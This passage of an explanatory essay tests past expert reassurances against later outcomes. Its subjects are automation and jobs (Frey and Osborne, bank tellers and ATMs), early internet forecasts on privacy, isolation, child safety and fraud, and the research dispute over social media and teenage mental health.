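The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987) was the main official reassurance of the 1980s. Its expert panel reviewed existing studies and criticised the more pessimistic ones for assuming that offices would adopt new technology quickly and keep doing exactly the same work with it. One of these studies, by David Roessner and colleagues, projected that automation could displace up to 40% of the clerical jobs in finance and insurance by 2000. The United States had about 18.7 million clerical workers in 2000, slightly more than in 1980, though total employment had grown by more than a third. These national figures show no collapse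 in clerical work, but they can't test a forecast about two industries.

In the National Academies' *Findings*, the panel forecast that technology would not significantly raise total unemployment, "although individuals will face painful and costly adjustments". Its two main reasons were that firms take a long time to adopt new technology and that productivity growth, still well below its postwar average, showed no sign of a wave of automation. The panel also warned readers to treat most forecasts of which jobs would disappear with "considerable skepticism".

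This part of the panel's assessment held up. Unemployment fell from 6.2% in 1987 to 4.0% in 2000, and the economy added about 25 million jobs. The panel was also right about the hardship for displaced workers, since more than a million experienced workers a year had lost their jobs between 1979 and 1983, and a fifth to a third of displaced workers lacked basic skills.

The panel's reassurances about pay did less well. It expected earnings to keep rising with productivity, but the typical man's inflation-adjusted hourly pay fell until the mid-1990s before recovering. It also concluded that technology did not appear responsible for the growing inequality of household incomes. Acemoglu and Restrepo later attributed at least half of the change in wage gaps between groups of workers since 1980 to automation. The panel's statement may still have been correct, because it concerned households over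 an earlier period. But anyone who took it to mean that technology would not widen the gap between workers was misled. The forecast about earnings *held in part*, and the claim about inequality is *unresolved*.

### Forty-seven percent

The most famous number in the next scare came in 2013, when the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

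Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on the answers and applied it to 702 occupations, using official ratings of how much each job required dexterity, originality, persuasion and similar abilities. Any occupation with more than a 70% probability of being automatable counted as high-risk. Their estimate of how many jobs were at high risk covered only what computers could technically do. They did not try to predict how many jobs employers would automate or how many new jobs would appear, but many people repeated the number as if it meant half of all workers would soon be unemployed.

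An obvious weakness of Frey and Osborne's estimates is that people in the same occupation do different things. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of individual workers' tasks, and in 2016 put the share of jobs at high risk at 9%. In 2022 Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that writers on automation had often called endangered, and found little sign that they were losing jobs faster than before. Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% chance of automation, but their number rose from about 1.6 million to 2 million between 2013 and 2023. The number of accountants, at 94%, also rose. Telemarketers, at 99%, lost more than half their jobs, partly because of call-blocking and foreign call centres.

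The popular prediction of mass unemployment within a decade was wrong. Frey and Osborne's original estimate is harder to judge, because it runs to about 2033 and could be right even if nobody loses a job. Its low-risk predictions may turn out to be less accurate than its high-risk ones. Frey and Osborne gave writers and software developers only about a 4% chance of automation because they thought originality would remain difficult for computers, but language models learned to write prose and software before anyone had automated most trucks.

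Economists in this period were less reassuring than people tend to remember. In 2017 the panel that had earlier voted on automation's past effects considered the claim that robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment in rich countries if job training and labour-market institutions stayed the same. More members agreed than disagreed, and many were uncertain. Nearly all thought the gains would be large enough to compensate the people who lost out, though this does not mean those people would actually be compensated.

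In Pew's 2014 survey, 52% of the wider group, mostly technology experts, expected technology to cause no net loss of jobs by 2025. Total American employment rose by about 17 million between 2014 and 2025, so their reassurance held on its plainest reading, though nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without technological change.

### The MIT task force

In November 2020 a task force at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by the economist David Autor, the engineer David Mindell and the policy researcher Elisabeth Reynolds, published its conclusions after more than two years of work. It expected new technology to transform work gradually, over decades, and ageing rich countries to have more vacancies than workers for the next twenty years. Like the National Commission in 1966, the task force took workers' problems seriously. It thought the United States had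 let ordinary workers' pay stagnate while productivity grew, and proposed higher minimum wages, better unemployment insurance and more training.

The task force had considerable evidence for its belief that change would be slow. Its researchers had visited factories, warehouses and hospitals and seen how long it took to make a robot useful. They regarded the AI of the time as a set of tools, each good at a narrow task. But five months before the task force finished, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose on almost any subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the task force finished, and within a few years language models could write, translate and program well enough to do many office tasks.

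The 1966 Commission had allowed 14 years between a discovery and its first commercial use. Google researchers published the design behind language models in 2017, and a product based on it was in worldwide use less than six years later. Studying factories was a sensible way to learn about robots, but it is less useful for software that runs in a web browser and needs no installation or new building.

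The task force's reassurance about the pace of AI therefore quickly *failed* for written work. Its forecast about vacancies will remain *unresolved* until about 2040.

### The bank tellers

Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) cites data from the economist James Bessen in which the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as cash machines spread. American banks began installing the machines around 1970. They seemed an obvious threat to tellers' jobs because they did what customers mostly went to tellers for. In 2011, President Obama was still using them as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers.

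Bessen gave two reasons. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers needed at the average urban branch from 20 to about 13, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services. The new branches made up for most of the lost jobs, since 143 branches with 13 tellers each employ 1,859 people, compared with 2,000 at 100 branches with 20 each. But banks also expanded because Congress and the states were removing restrictions on where they could open branches. Without those legal changes, the machines might have eliminated many more teller jobs.

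Economists took up the story as a favourite answer to Frey and Osborne, who had given tellers a 98% chance of automation. By then it was already going out of date. Customers had begun to bank on their phones, which they could do without visiting a branch at all, and banks started closing branches. Suppose an expert had told tellers in 1980 that automation would not reduce their numbers. The verdict would depend on when someone checked:

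| Year of checking | Tellers | Tellers per 1,000 workers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (when the expert spoke) | about 500,000 | 5.0 | |
| 2010 | about 550,000 | 4.0 | Held |
| 2016 | 502,700 | 3.3 | Held, barely |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 2.1 | Failed |

If the expert had spoken only of cash machines, the verdict for 2025 would be *unresolved*, because phones caused most of the later loss of teller jobs. The figures in the third column would have been an earlier warning, because tellers' share of the workforce was shrinking throughout the decades when their number was rising.

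Official forecasters predicted the decline in teller jobs but underestimated its speed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2016 that the number of tellers would fall by 8% in ten years, but it fell by 33% in nine. In its *Tellers* profile, the bureau now projects a further 13% fall by 2035, as banks close more branches and more capable machines take over tasks such as issuing cards.

Someone who became a bank teller at 25 in 1980 could have worked for thirty years while the occupation grew. But for someone who started at 25 in 2010, after hearing that cash machines hadn't harmed tellers, more than a third of the jobs had disappeared by 2025, when they were 40.

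## What did experts expect of the early internet, and what happened?

Few people outside universities and laboratories had used the internet in 1990. As it spread, the public worried less about jobs than about their private lives. People feared that governments and companies would watch them, that they would lose touch with friends and neighbours, that predators would reach their children, and that criminals would rob them online. Two large collections of expert statements from the time contain fewer reassurances than one might expect.

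### Two collections of forecasts

The older collection, Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Elon professor Janna Anderson and 65 students compiled it in 2003. According to Elon University, they listed 200 well-known internet figures, then spent eight months searching books, newspapers and magazines for predictions by them or anyone else. The collection leans slightly towards people who wrote whole books about the future, especially Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab. Because the search began with famous internet people, it probably also found more engineers than child psychologists or fraud investigators. The team did not score the predictions.

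Starting in 2004, Elon and the Pew Research Center questioned experts directly. For the first round, reported in *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005), the researchers emailed a list of experts and asked them to forward the invitation to colleagues and friends. They received 1,286 replies, some from people simply interested in the subject. About half had been online before 1993. The researchers could not calculate a margin of error because the respondents were not a random sample of any known group. Later rounds drew on different people, so a change in the answers from one round to the next doesn't show that experts changed their minds.

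The questions were also awkward. Pew Research Center explained that it wrote them to provoke reactions, and that some combined several claims. Respondents could agree, disagree or "challenge" a statement, and between 15% and 20% skipped each one. These are some of the 2004 results:

| Statement about the next ten years (shortened) | Agreed | Disagreed | Challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be at least one devastating attack on the network or the power grid. | 66% | 11% | 7% |
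| Networked devices will allow more surveillance, leading to more arrests. | 59% | 15% | 8% |
| The internet will substantially increase civic involvement. | 42% | 29% | 13% |
| The internet will greatly enlarge social networks, which will enhance trust in society. | 39% | 20% | 27% |
| Security concerns will be solved, and most American votes will be cast online. | 32% | 35% | 15% |

Respondents challenged the statement about trust more than any other. Many accepted that people would know more people but did not see why they would trust each other more. In replies to Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, the security specialist Simson Garfinkel expected mostly "low-value, low-trust relationships", and the network pioneer Louis Pouzin thought information would become harder to verify. F. Hassencahl of Old Dominion University was already receiving emails that linked to fake bank websites.

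The doubters were right that trust would not rise. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, about a third of respondents in the mid-2000s said that most people can be trusted, and the share was no higher in 2014.

### Forecasts for 2020

*Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, December 2020) reviewed eight trends that experts had considered between 2005 and 2011. The experts were asked two separate questions about one of these trends, virtual and augmented reality.

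| Forecast for 2020 (shortened) | Asked in | Experts' view | What had happened by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet will make people smarter and improve their choices. | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Unclear, with some signs of harm to attention |
| The internet will have made people much more tolerant. | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Extremists had also found each other online |
| Technology companies will have to help protect citizens from their governments. | 2011 | 51% agreed | Some resisted governments and others helped them censor |
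| English will displace some other languages. | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | English led, but many other languages thrived online |
| Virtual reality will make most people more productive, and addict many. | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | It had not reached the mass market |
| Most well-equipped users will spend part of the day in augmented or virtual worlds. | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Most people did not |
| Few lines will divide work from personal time, "and that's OK". | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | The lines had blurred, especially in the pandemic |
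| Mobile connections will be available to anyone anywhere, very cheaply. | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | 93% of people had 3G coverage or better, but prices varied enormously |
| Institutions will be much more efficient and responsive. | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Mixed |

In Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020), Rainie, who had helped to run the surveys, called most of the experts' predictions "striking in their accuracy". This is generous. The majority was clearly wrong about virtual and augmented reality, and half right about mobile connections, since a gigabyte of data cost $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $75.20 in nearby Zimbabwe. Vogels and colleagues called the forecast about work and personal time "indisputably true", but did not check its claims that people would give up the old boundaries willingly and be better off.

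The majority rejected only two of the nine statements and was broadly right both times. Of the seven it accepted, at most one came true in full. Its success with the two rejections may not reflect special insight, because a bold statement with several parts is likely to be wrong somewhere.

The forecast about intelligence came out of a dispute between two writers. Nicholas Carr had argued in *The Atlantic* that easy searching and constant distraction were weakening people's concentration. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, replied that people were getting better at finding meaning in confusion. Asked again in 2020, Carr felt vindicated and cited experiments in which merely having a phone nearby reduced people's working memory, though later attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. Cascio still thought searching for information did little harm, but he admitted he had "entirely missed" the internet's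 effect on emotion and now thought Facebook was a greater danger than Google. In 2009, the experts were asked whether Google would make people stupid, and neither of the statements offered to them mentioned emotion.

### Privacy

Experts never agreed that privacy was safe. Elon University found that most of the relevant statements from the early 1990s were predictions that governments and businesses would track people more, and many activists were deeply worried. The 2004 respondents also expected more tracking, by about four to one.

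The reassurances that do exist came with conditions. Roy Want, an engineer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had invented the "active badge", which sent out an infrared signal every 15 seconds so that a computer could locate its wearer. Want told *Wired* in 1995 that the benefits were very great, provided "the people who are in control respect our privacy". William Mitchell of MIT compared online life to living in a city, where people accept being seen in return for the advantages. But he added that society would need new rules about who could collect and combine personal data, and "had better get them right".

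Most adults in rich countries now carry a phone, which is far more capable than the badge. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. In 2018 Facebook admitted that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, might have obtained data on up to 87 million users. The people in control had not reliably respected privacy, so Want's condition was not met and the reassurance is *unresolved*. That verdict is fair to Want, but the reassurance would not have helped anyone decide whether to wear the badge, because people were worried about whether the condition would be met.

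In 2011, a narrow majority of experts expected that a Western company that helped an authoritarian government monitor or block protesters would face significant penalties in other markets. Another 34% chose the opposite scenario, in which companies would earn significant income from filtering their services for such governments. Vogels and colleagues concluded that neither scenario had come about. Some companies worked with governments to censor critics, and governments shut down the internet 213 times in 2019.

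### Isolation

In *The Road Ahead* (1995), Bill Gates tried to reassure people who feared that homes would become so entertaining that nobody would leave them. "I don't think that's going to happen," he wrote in a passage recorded by Elon University, and he predicted that people would "spend almost as much time out of their homes".

The first careful study appeared to contradict Gates. In 1995 and 1996 the HomeNet project at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh computers and free internet accounts. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. Software recorded how much each person used the internet, and surveys measured their social lives and moods before and after this period. People who used the internet more became lonelier and less socially involved, and had more symptoms of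 depression. This was a paradox because they used the internet mainly to communicate.

*The New York Times* put the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". But most of the effects were tiny. For example, people's local social circles shrank on average from 24 people to 23, according to the reference publisher ABC-CLIO. HomeNet also had no comparison group without the internet. The families already had unusually strong social ties, and few of their friends were online yet, so they may have had more to lose and less to gain from going online than later users did.

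*Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) then analysed a third survey, from February 1998, using data on 208 people from the original families. Greater use no longer predicted loneliness. Depressive symptoms had risen with internet use in the first period but fell with it in the second. Only stress still increased with use. The researchers could not tell whether the families had learned to use the internet better or it had become more useful as their friends joined.

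Starting in 1998, they also spent a year following a new group of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, according to *Internet Paradox Revisited*. The researchers planned an experiment, offering free internet service to a random half of the households with new computers and $225 to the other half. But within six months, 84% of the households that got the money had internet access, compared with 94% of those with the free service. With so little difference between the two groups, the researchers had to compare heavier users with lighter ones instead.

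This time the heavier users did better on most measures. Their social circles grew, they saw more of their friends and family in person, and they became slightly more trusting, although they also reported more stress and learned less about Pittsburgh. The benefits went mainly to outgoing people. Introverts who used the internet more were lonelier and had lower self-esteem. The alarm of 1998 had therefore weakened within three years, but there was still reason to worry about introverts, who were probably the people their relatives had been worried about.

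Datamation reports that 85% of 895 respondents to a 2010 Elon and Pew survey of technology experts said the internet had mostly been good for their own social world and would become more so by 2020, while 14% took the opposite view. The respondents were describing their own lives, and they may have been better placed than most people to benefit. Their forecast is *unresolved* because nobody asked the same people again.

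Gates's forecast is easier to check. In *Homebound*, Sharkey (2024) used diaries in which Americans aged 15 and over recorded where they spent each hour of a day. Between 2003 and 2022, time at home rose by 99 minutes a day, which cut time away from home by about a fifth, from roughly seven and a half hours. Much of the change, but not all, came with the pandemic. Those aged 15 to 24 were already spending 57 more minutes a day at home in 2019 than in 2003, and 124 more by 2022. ScienceBlog describes a separate study in which Americans were still spending nearly an hour less outside the home each day than in 2019.

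Gates was therefore wrong about time at home, at least by 2022. The larger claim, that the internet would not isolate people, is *unresolved*. Sharkey did not try to measure how much of the change the internet had caused. People who spent more time at home spent less time with friends but more with family, so more time at home did not necessarily mean isolation.

### Danger to children

The Elon database includes warnings from the mid-1990s about pornography and predators who would use the internet to seduce children. Congress responded in 1996 with the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. When civil liberties groups challenged the law, one reassurance came from the government's own witness. Howard Schmidt, a computer-crime investigator for the US Air Force, testified that the "odds are slim" of anyone coming across a sexually explicit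 site by accident. The Supreme Court repeated the phrase in 1997 when it struck down the main parts of the law.

David Finkelhor, Kimberly Mitchell and Janis Wolak of the University of New Hampshire soon tested this by surveying 1,501 regular internet users aged 10 to 17. In the past year, a quarter had seen sexual pictures they did not want to see. For a child who went online three times a week, that would be consistent with odds of about one in 500 each time. Schmidt was probably right about a single visit, but a parent would have cared about the whole year. His claim could refer to either, so it is *unresolved*.

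The same survey found that 19% had received an unwanted sexual approach online in the past year, though many of these came from other young people and few led to attempts at contact offline. Repeat surveys found 13% in 2005 and 9% in 2010. Confirmed cases of child sexual abuse in the United States also fell by about 60% between 1992 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet had caused a general rise in abuse.

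In 2008 a task force led by John Palfrey of Harvard concluded that the risks to children online were mostly similar to those offline, and that bullying by other children was the most common threat. Its members included Facebook, Google and MySpace, and some of the state attorneys general who had asked for the study rejected its findings. The reassurance about predators *held* on the figures available by 2010, but it is now *unresolved*. In 2024 the US clearing house for such cases received more than 546,000 reports of adults trying to entice children online, nearly three times as many as in 2023. A new law requiring companies to report these cases explains some of the increase. Whether social media harms teenagers' mental health is a separate dispute.

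### Crime and fraud

Experts were more worried about crime than about anything else. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, said in 1995 that a criminal with a network could attack a million people, while one with a gun might attack only one. William Tafoya of the FBI thought criminals would soon get ahead of the police. Steven Bellovin and William Cheswick, who wrote a standard book on protecting networks, were certain that the security problem would not go away.

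The fraud they feared did arrive. Americans reported losses of about $18 million to the FBI's internet fraud centre in 2001 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Inflation and more victims knowing where to complain explain some of that growth, but they can't account for a rise of more than 900 times. The third of respondents in 2004 who agreed that security concerns would be solved within ten years were plainly wrong. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the National Security Agency, had understood the problem better. He remarked in 1995 that breaking encryption only had to cost more than bribing the cleaner. Much of the fraud since then has worked by deceiving people rather than by breaking encryption.

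Experts were too alarmed about large attacks, however. Two-thirds of the 2004 respondents expected a devastating attack on the network or the American power grid by 2014, and none came. In 2015 hackers did cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but only for a few hours. Some of the minority who challenged the prediction, according to Fox and colleagues, did not expect any attack to kill people or cause a very long outage, and they were right.

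Gates was less worried about accidents than about attacks. In another 1995 passage recorded by Elon University, he wrote that the network would be "thoroughly decentralized", so a single failure was unlikely to have a widespread effect. That was a reasonable description of the early internet, but the reassurance eventually failed because businesses moved much of their computing to a few large providers. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud service disrupted banks, games and messaging apps around the world.

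Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had once tracked down a hacker, argued in 1995 that online shopping would never work because buying and selling required personal contact. Quartz notes that he was partly right about fraud and security, which were problems for early online shops. But Amazon began selling books that July, and by 2024 Americans were making about a sixth of their retail purchases online. Like the engineer who told the compositors that the typesetting machine would always jam, Stoll did not say what would happen to the people whose livelihoods it might affect if the technology worked.

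## Were experts right to doubt that social media harms teenagers?

In 2011, 36% of American high-school girls said in a government survey that they had felt sad or hopeless for weeks at a time in the past year. The figure rose to 47% in 2019 and 57% in 2021, during the pandemic. Fewer boys reported this, but their share rose too. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds also fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data.

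Teenagers' mental health declined during the same years that most of them got smartphones and moved much of their social life onto Instagram, Snapchat and similar platforms. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in his 2024 bestseller *The Anxious Generation* that the platforms were a major cause of the decline. Many psychologists who had studied the question for years disagreed.

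### What the doubters claimed

The best-known doubter is Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine. She reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* and wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". A lack of evidence for large effects is compatible with a small average harm, or with serious harm to a minority.

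Niklas Johannes, Philipp Masur, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski went further in 2024, writing that most scholars agreed that "concerns about general social media use don't seem warranted." They asked whether it might be prudent to stop paying for research into effects that did not seem to exist.

Social media companies preferred the more cautious reading of the research. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, told senators in January 2024 that existing research had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health in young people. He cited a review published the month before by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The reviewers had found that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health "at the population level", meaning across teenagers as a whole, but they had also concluded that social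 media can harm adolescents as well as help them.

### Radio addicts and comic books

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, gave the doubters their best historical argument in a 2020 paper on what she called the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". In 1941 the American doctor Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Adults had similar fears about novels, comic books, television and video games. Sociologists call a public fear a moral panic when they judge it out of proportion to the evidence.

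Orben describes a cycle with four stages. Young people take up a new technology quickly, and their parents worry. Politicians adopt the worry but leave scientists to find out whether it is justified. The scientists have no good theory from studying the last technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as how many hours a day children use the new one. Their answers take years, and by then the public is worrying about something newer.

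This explains why the research is slow, but it doesn't show that the earlier fears were wrong. People may stop worrying about a technology because it is harmless or because they have got used to the harm. Haidt and Rausch argue that social media is different because parents now describe changes in their own children, whereas newspaper stories drove the comic-book panic. The difference is small, since plenty of parents blamed television for what they saw at home. A better argument is that many young people agree with their parents. In a 2024 survey that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never existed and 34% said so of Instagram, compared with 17% for Netflix.

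Orben has since argued that when nobody can produce safety information about a digital product quickly enough, policymakers should accept weaker evidence as enough to start testing remedies, rather than wait.

### What 0.4% means

In 2019 Orben and Przybylski published the analysis that doubters cite most. They used three large surveys covering 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Researchers using such surveys can measure well-being and technology use in many ways and adjust for different background factors, so Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands of defensible analyses and looked at the whole range of results. Teenagers who used more digital technology did report lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Low well-being was linked almost as strongly to eating potatoes regularly as to technology use, and about four times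 as strongly to being bullied.

The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% means a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. With a correlation of that size, about 52% of the half of teenagers who use technology more would be in the less happy half of all teenagers, compared with 50% if technology use and well-being were unrelated.

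But this way of measuring can also make a considerable risk look trivial. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, 200 of whom are heavy users of social media. Forty of the heavy users are depressed (20%), and so are 80 of the other 800 (10%). Heavy users have twice the risk, and if social media is the reason, it accounts for 20 of the 120 cases. Yet heavy use explains only about 1.5% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users.

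Haidt and Rausch prefer to compare risks. In one of the surveys that Orben and Przybylski used, British 14-year-olds who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65.

They also object to what they call "blending". The 2019 analysis combined social media with other screen use, girls with boys, and depression with many other outcomes. When other researchers separated these in the same surveys, they found much stronger links for girls' social media use. Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled 226 studies. Social media use had a correlation of only 0.01 with overall well-being, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Heavier users also tended to report better social lives, which helped to offset the links with depression and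 anxiety in the overall figure.

This objection is largely right. The public was mainly worried about girls, social media and depression, and an average that includes other groups, technologies and outcomes does not address that worry. But researchers who try enough subgroups will find some strong results by chance. A correlation measured at a single time cannot show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spend more time on social media.

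### Following the same teenagers

Odgers has tried to settle this by following young people over time. In a 2019 study with Michaeline Jensen and others, 388 adolescents in North Carolina reported their technology use in 2015. A year or more later, they answered daily questions on their phones about their use and mood for two weeks. Those who had used more technology in 2015 did not have more symptoms later, and the adolescents did not feel worse on days they used it more. In a more recent talk, reported in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she described studies of thousands of 10-to-14-year-olds since 2008. Depressed girls used social media more, but their use did not seem to predict later depression.

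The biggest recent study on her side comes from the University of Manchester, where Qiqi Cheng and colleagues surveyed 25,600 English pupils, aged roughly 12 to 15, once a year from 2021 to 2023. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* explains that they compared each pupil's social media use and mental health with that pupil's own usual levels. Girls who spent more time on social media than usual, say four hours a day instead of two, were on average no more anxious or unhappy than usual the following year, and the same was true of boys. This comparison avoids the common mistake of blaming social media for lasting differences between teenagers who use it a lot and those who don't.

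However, the study's measurements were a year apart, so they would have missed a pupil who was miserable in the spring because of something online and recovered by the autumn. The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out shorter-term harm. They also relied on pupils' own estimates of their hours, which are often wrong. Cheng and a colleague, Neil Humphrey, nevertheless wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. Their study didn't test a ban. It looked at what happened when individual pupils used social media a little more than usual, which is very different from a whole school giving it up.

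American researchers got a different result using data from a project that has followed nearly 12,000 children since they were 9 or 10. They also compared each child with that child's own usual level. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Other research on the same children, cited by Haidt and Rausch, also found that early emotional problems did not predict later social media use. The American children were younger than the Manchester pupils, which may help explain the different results. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found signs that British girls were most sensitive to social media at ages 11 to 13 and boys at 14 and 15.

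### What happens when people quit

Experiments can show cause and effect more directly, because they randomly assign people to give up social media or keep using it. Haidt and Rausch rely on a meta-analysis of 32 of these experiments, with 5,544 participants. It reports effects in standard deviations, which show how large a change is relative to the usual differences between people. Cutting back reduced depression by 0.19 and anxiety by 0.28, and improved well-being by 0.22. An improvement of 0.19 would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 58% of it.

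The psychologist Christopher Ferguson had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 from stopping social media use, with a margin of error that included zero. When other researchers grouped his studies by the length of the break, people who stopped for less than a week felt worse (by 0.175), while those who stopped for longer felt better (by 0.156). This makes sense if people miss their apps at first. But the researchers chose this grouping after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

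Participants in all these experiments know whether they have given up Instagram, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. The average trial in the larger meta-analysis had only about 170 participants, and journals are more likely to publish a small trial if it finds an effect. Much of this research uses university students and other adults, not 14-year-olds.

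The largest experiment found a smaller effect. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, working with Meta, paid about 35,000 adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election, some for six weeks and others for one. Six weeks off Facebook made people feel better by about 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram by about 0.04. Women under 25, the group closest to the teenage girls people worry about, benefited most from leaving Instagram.

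Even a small average effect can matter across a country. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale on which people average about 51 points, with a standard deviation of 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. Just under 8% of people would score below 41. If everyone's score rises by 0.22 standard deviations, that share drops to about 5%, a fall of more than a third. But if scores rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, close to what Allcott's team found, the share drops to about 7%, a fall of about one-eleventh. Both calculations assume that everyone benefits equally, although some people probably gain a lot and others lose.

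Experiments in which individuals quit social media may also understate its effect on a whole group, because they can't measure what each person would gain if everyone quit. A girl who quits alone can lose touch with friends who are still online. In a 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked what they would want if most other students on campus quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have paid to leave.

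### When the platforms arrived

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which comes closer to a test of what happens to a whole group. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used a national health survey to compare how students' answers changed when Facebook reached their college with how they changed at colleges that did not have it yet. Students' mental health got worse by about 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived. This is one of the best studies on either side, with a comparison about as good as the one for telephone operators. But the students were older than most of the teenagers in this dispute, and they used Facebook on computers, mostly before it had a news feed. The study shows that a social network can harm a group of young people, but it doesn't measure how much harm today's apps do.

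Haidt and Rausch describe studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health after broadband arrived, especially among young people and often more among girls and women. A similar study in England found the strongest effect among those online for more than five hours a day. But in one American study covering 2000 to 2008, well-being improved and suicides fell, which the researchers thought was mainly because broadband had helped local economies. Because broadband also brings games, pornography and late-night films, it is hard to say how much of any change, good or bad, came from social media.

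### Average effects and unsafe products

In their *World Happiness Report* chapter, Haidt and Rausch try to shift the question from whether social media caused the rise in mental illness after 2010 to whether it is a reasonably safe product for a child today. They accept that the historical question is harder, though they answer both by saying that social media does harm.

Averages matter much less for the question about safety. A toy that injures one child in twenty is unsafe even if the average child is fine. Haidt and Rausch list harms that do not depend on any correlation with depression, such as bullying, blackmail over sexual pictures, drug sales and approaches from adult strangers. They say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience these harms each year.

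Haidt and Rausch's totals are rougher than they look. They estimate that 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use social media. An internal survey found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 received unwanted sexual advances in a single week, and Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to all 39 million to get 5.7 million victims. The correct product is 5.1 million, and a rate for young Instagram users around the world may not apply to 19-year-old Americans who only watch YouTube. But even a much smaller number would be alarming.

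In the next chapter of the same report, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026), Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski make the cautious case. They argue that most of the evidence is correlational and that adolescents are poor judges of their own screen time. A teenager who scrolls for three hours also loses three hours of sleep, exercise or time with friends, and most studies can't show which of these matters. These are fair criticisms of the research on depression, but they apply much less to a report of blackmail.

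Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also examined why official bodies disagree. In 2023 the US Surgeon General called for further limits on children's access to social media, saying there was not enough evidence to call it sufficiently safe. The American Psychological Association said that social media was neither good nor bad in itself. The National Academies warned against going beyond the data and against strict age limits. The three bodies worked within about 18 months of each other, but when Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski audited their references, they found 617 scholarly articles with an overlap of less than 1%. Przybylski is a party to this dispute, as Haidt is, but anyone can check this finding against the reference lists.

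Both sides increasingly agree that counting hours is a poor way to measure what happens to teenagers online. An hour of jokes with friends and an hour of videos about self-harm count the same in a survey of time spent online. Haidt and Rausch's safety arguments mostly concern particular experiences and features, but their evidence on depression comes largely from studies that count hours, as does most of the evidence against them.

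Haidt and Rausch also disagree with Odgers about the standard of proof. They want readers to ask what is probably true, as a jury does in a civil case. They think that wrongly restricting social media would do little harm, because children would only have to wait until 16, while wrongly calling it safe could harm millions. Odgers thinks restrictions could do more harm than that. She expects bans to push children towards less regulated parts of the internet, let the platforms "off the hook", and distract governments from problems among adults, such as the doubling of parents' deaths from overdoses between 2011 and 2021. Many teenagers also value the platforms. In a Pew Research Center survey, 74% said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

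A parent can agree with a scientist that harm is unproven and still keep a 12-year-old off Instagram, because the parent only needs to think that the risk outweighs the benefit.

### What researchers believe

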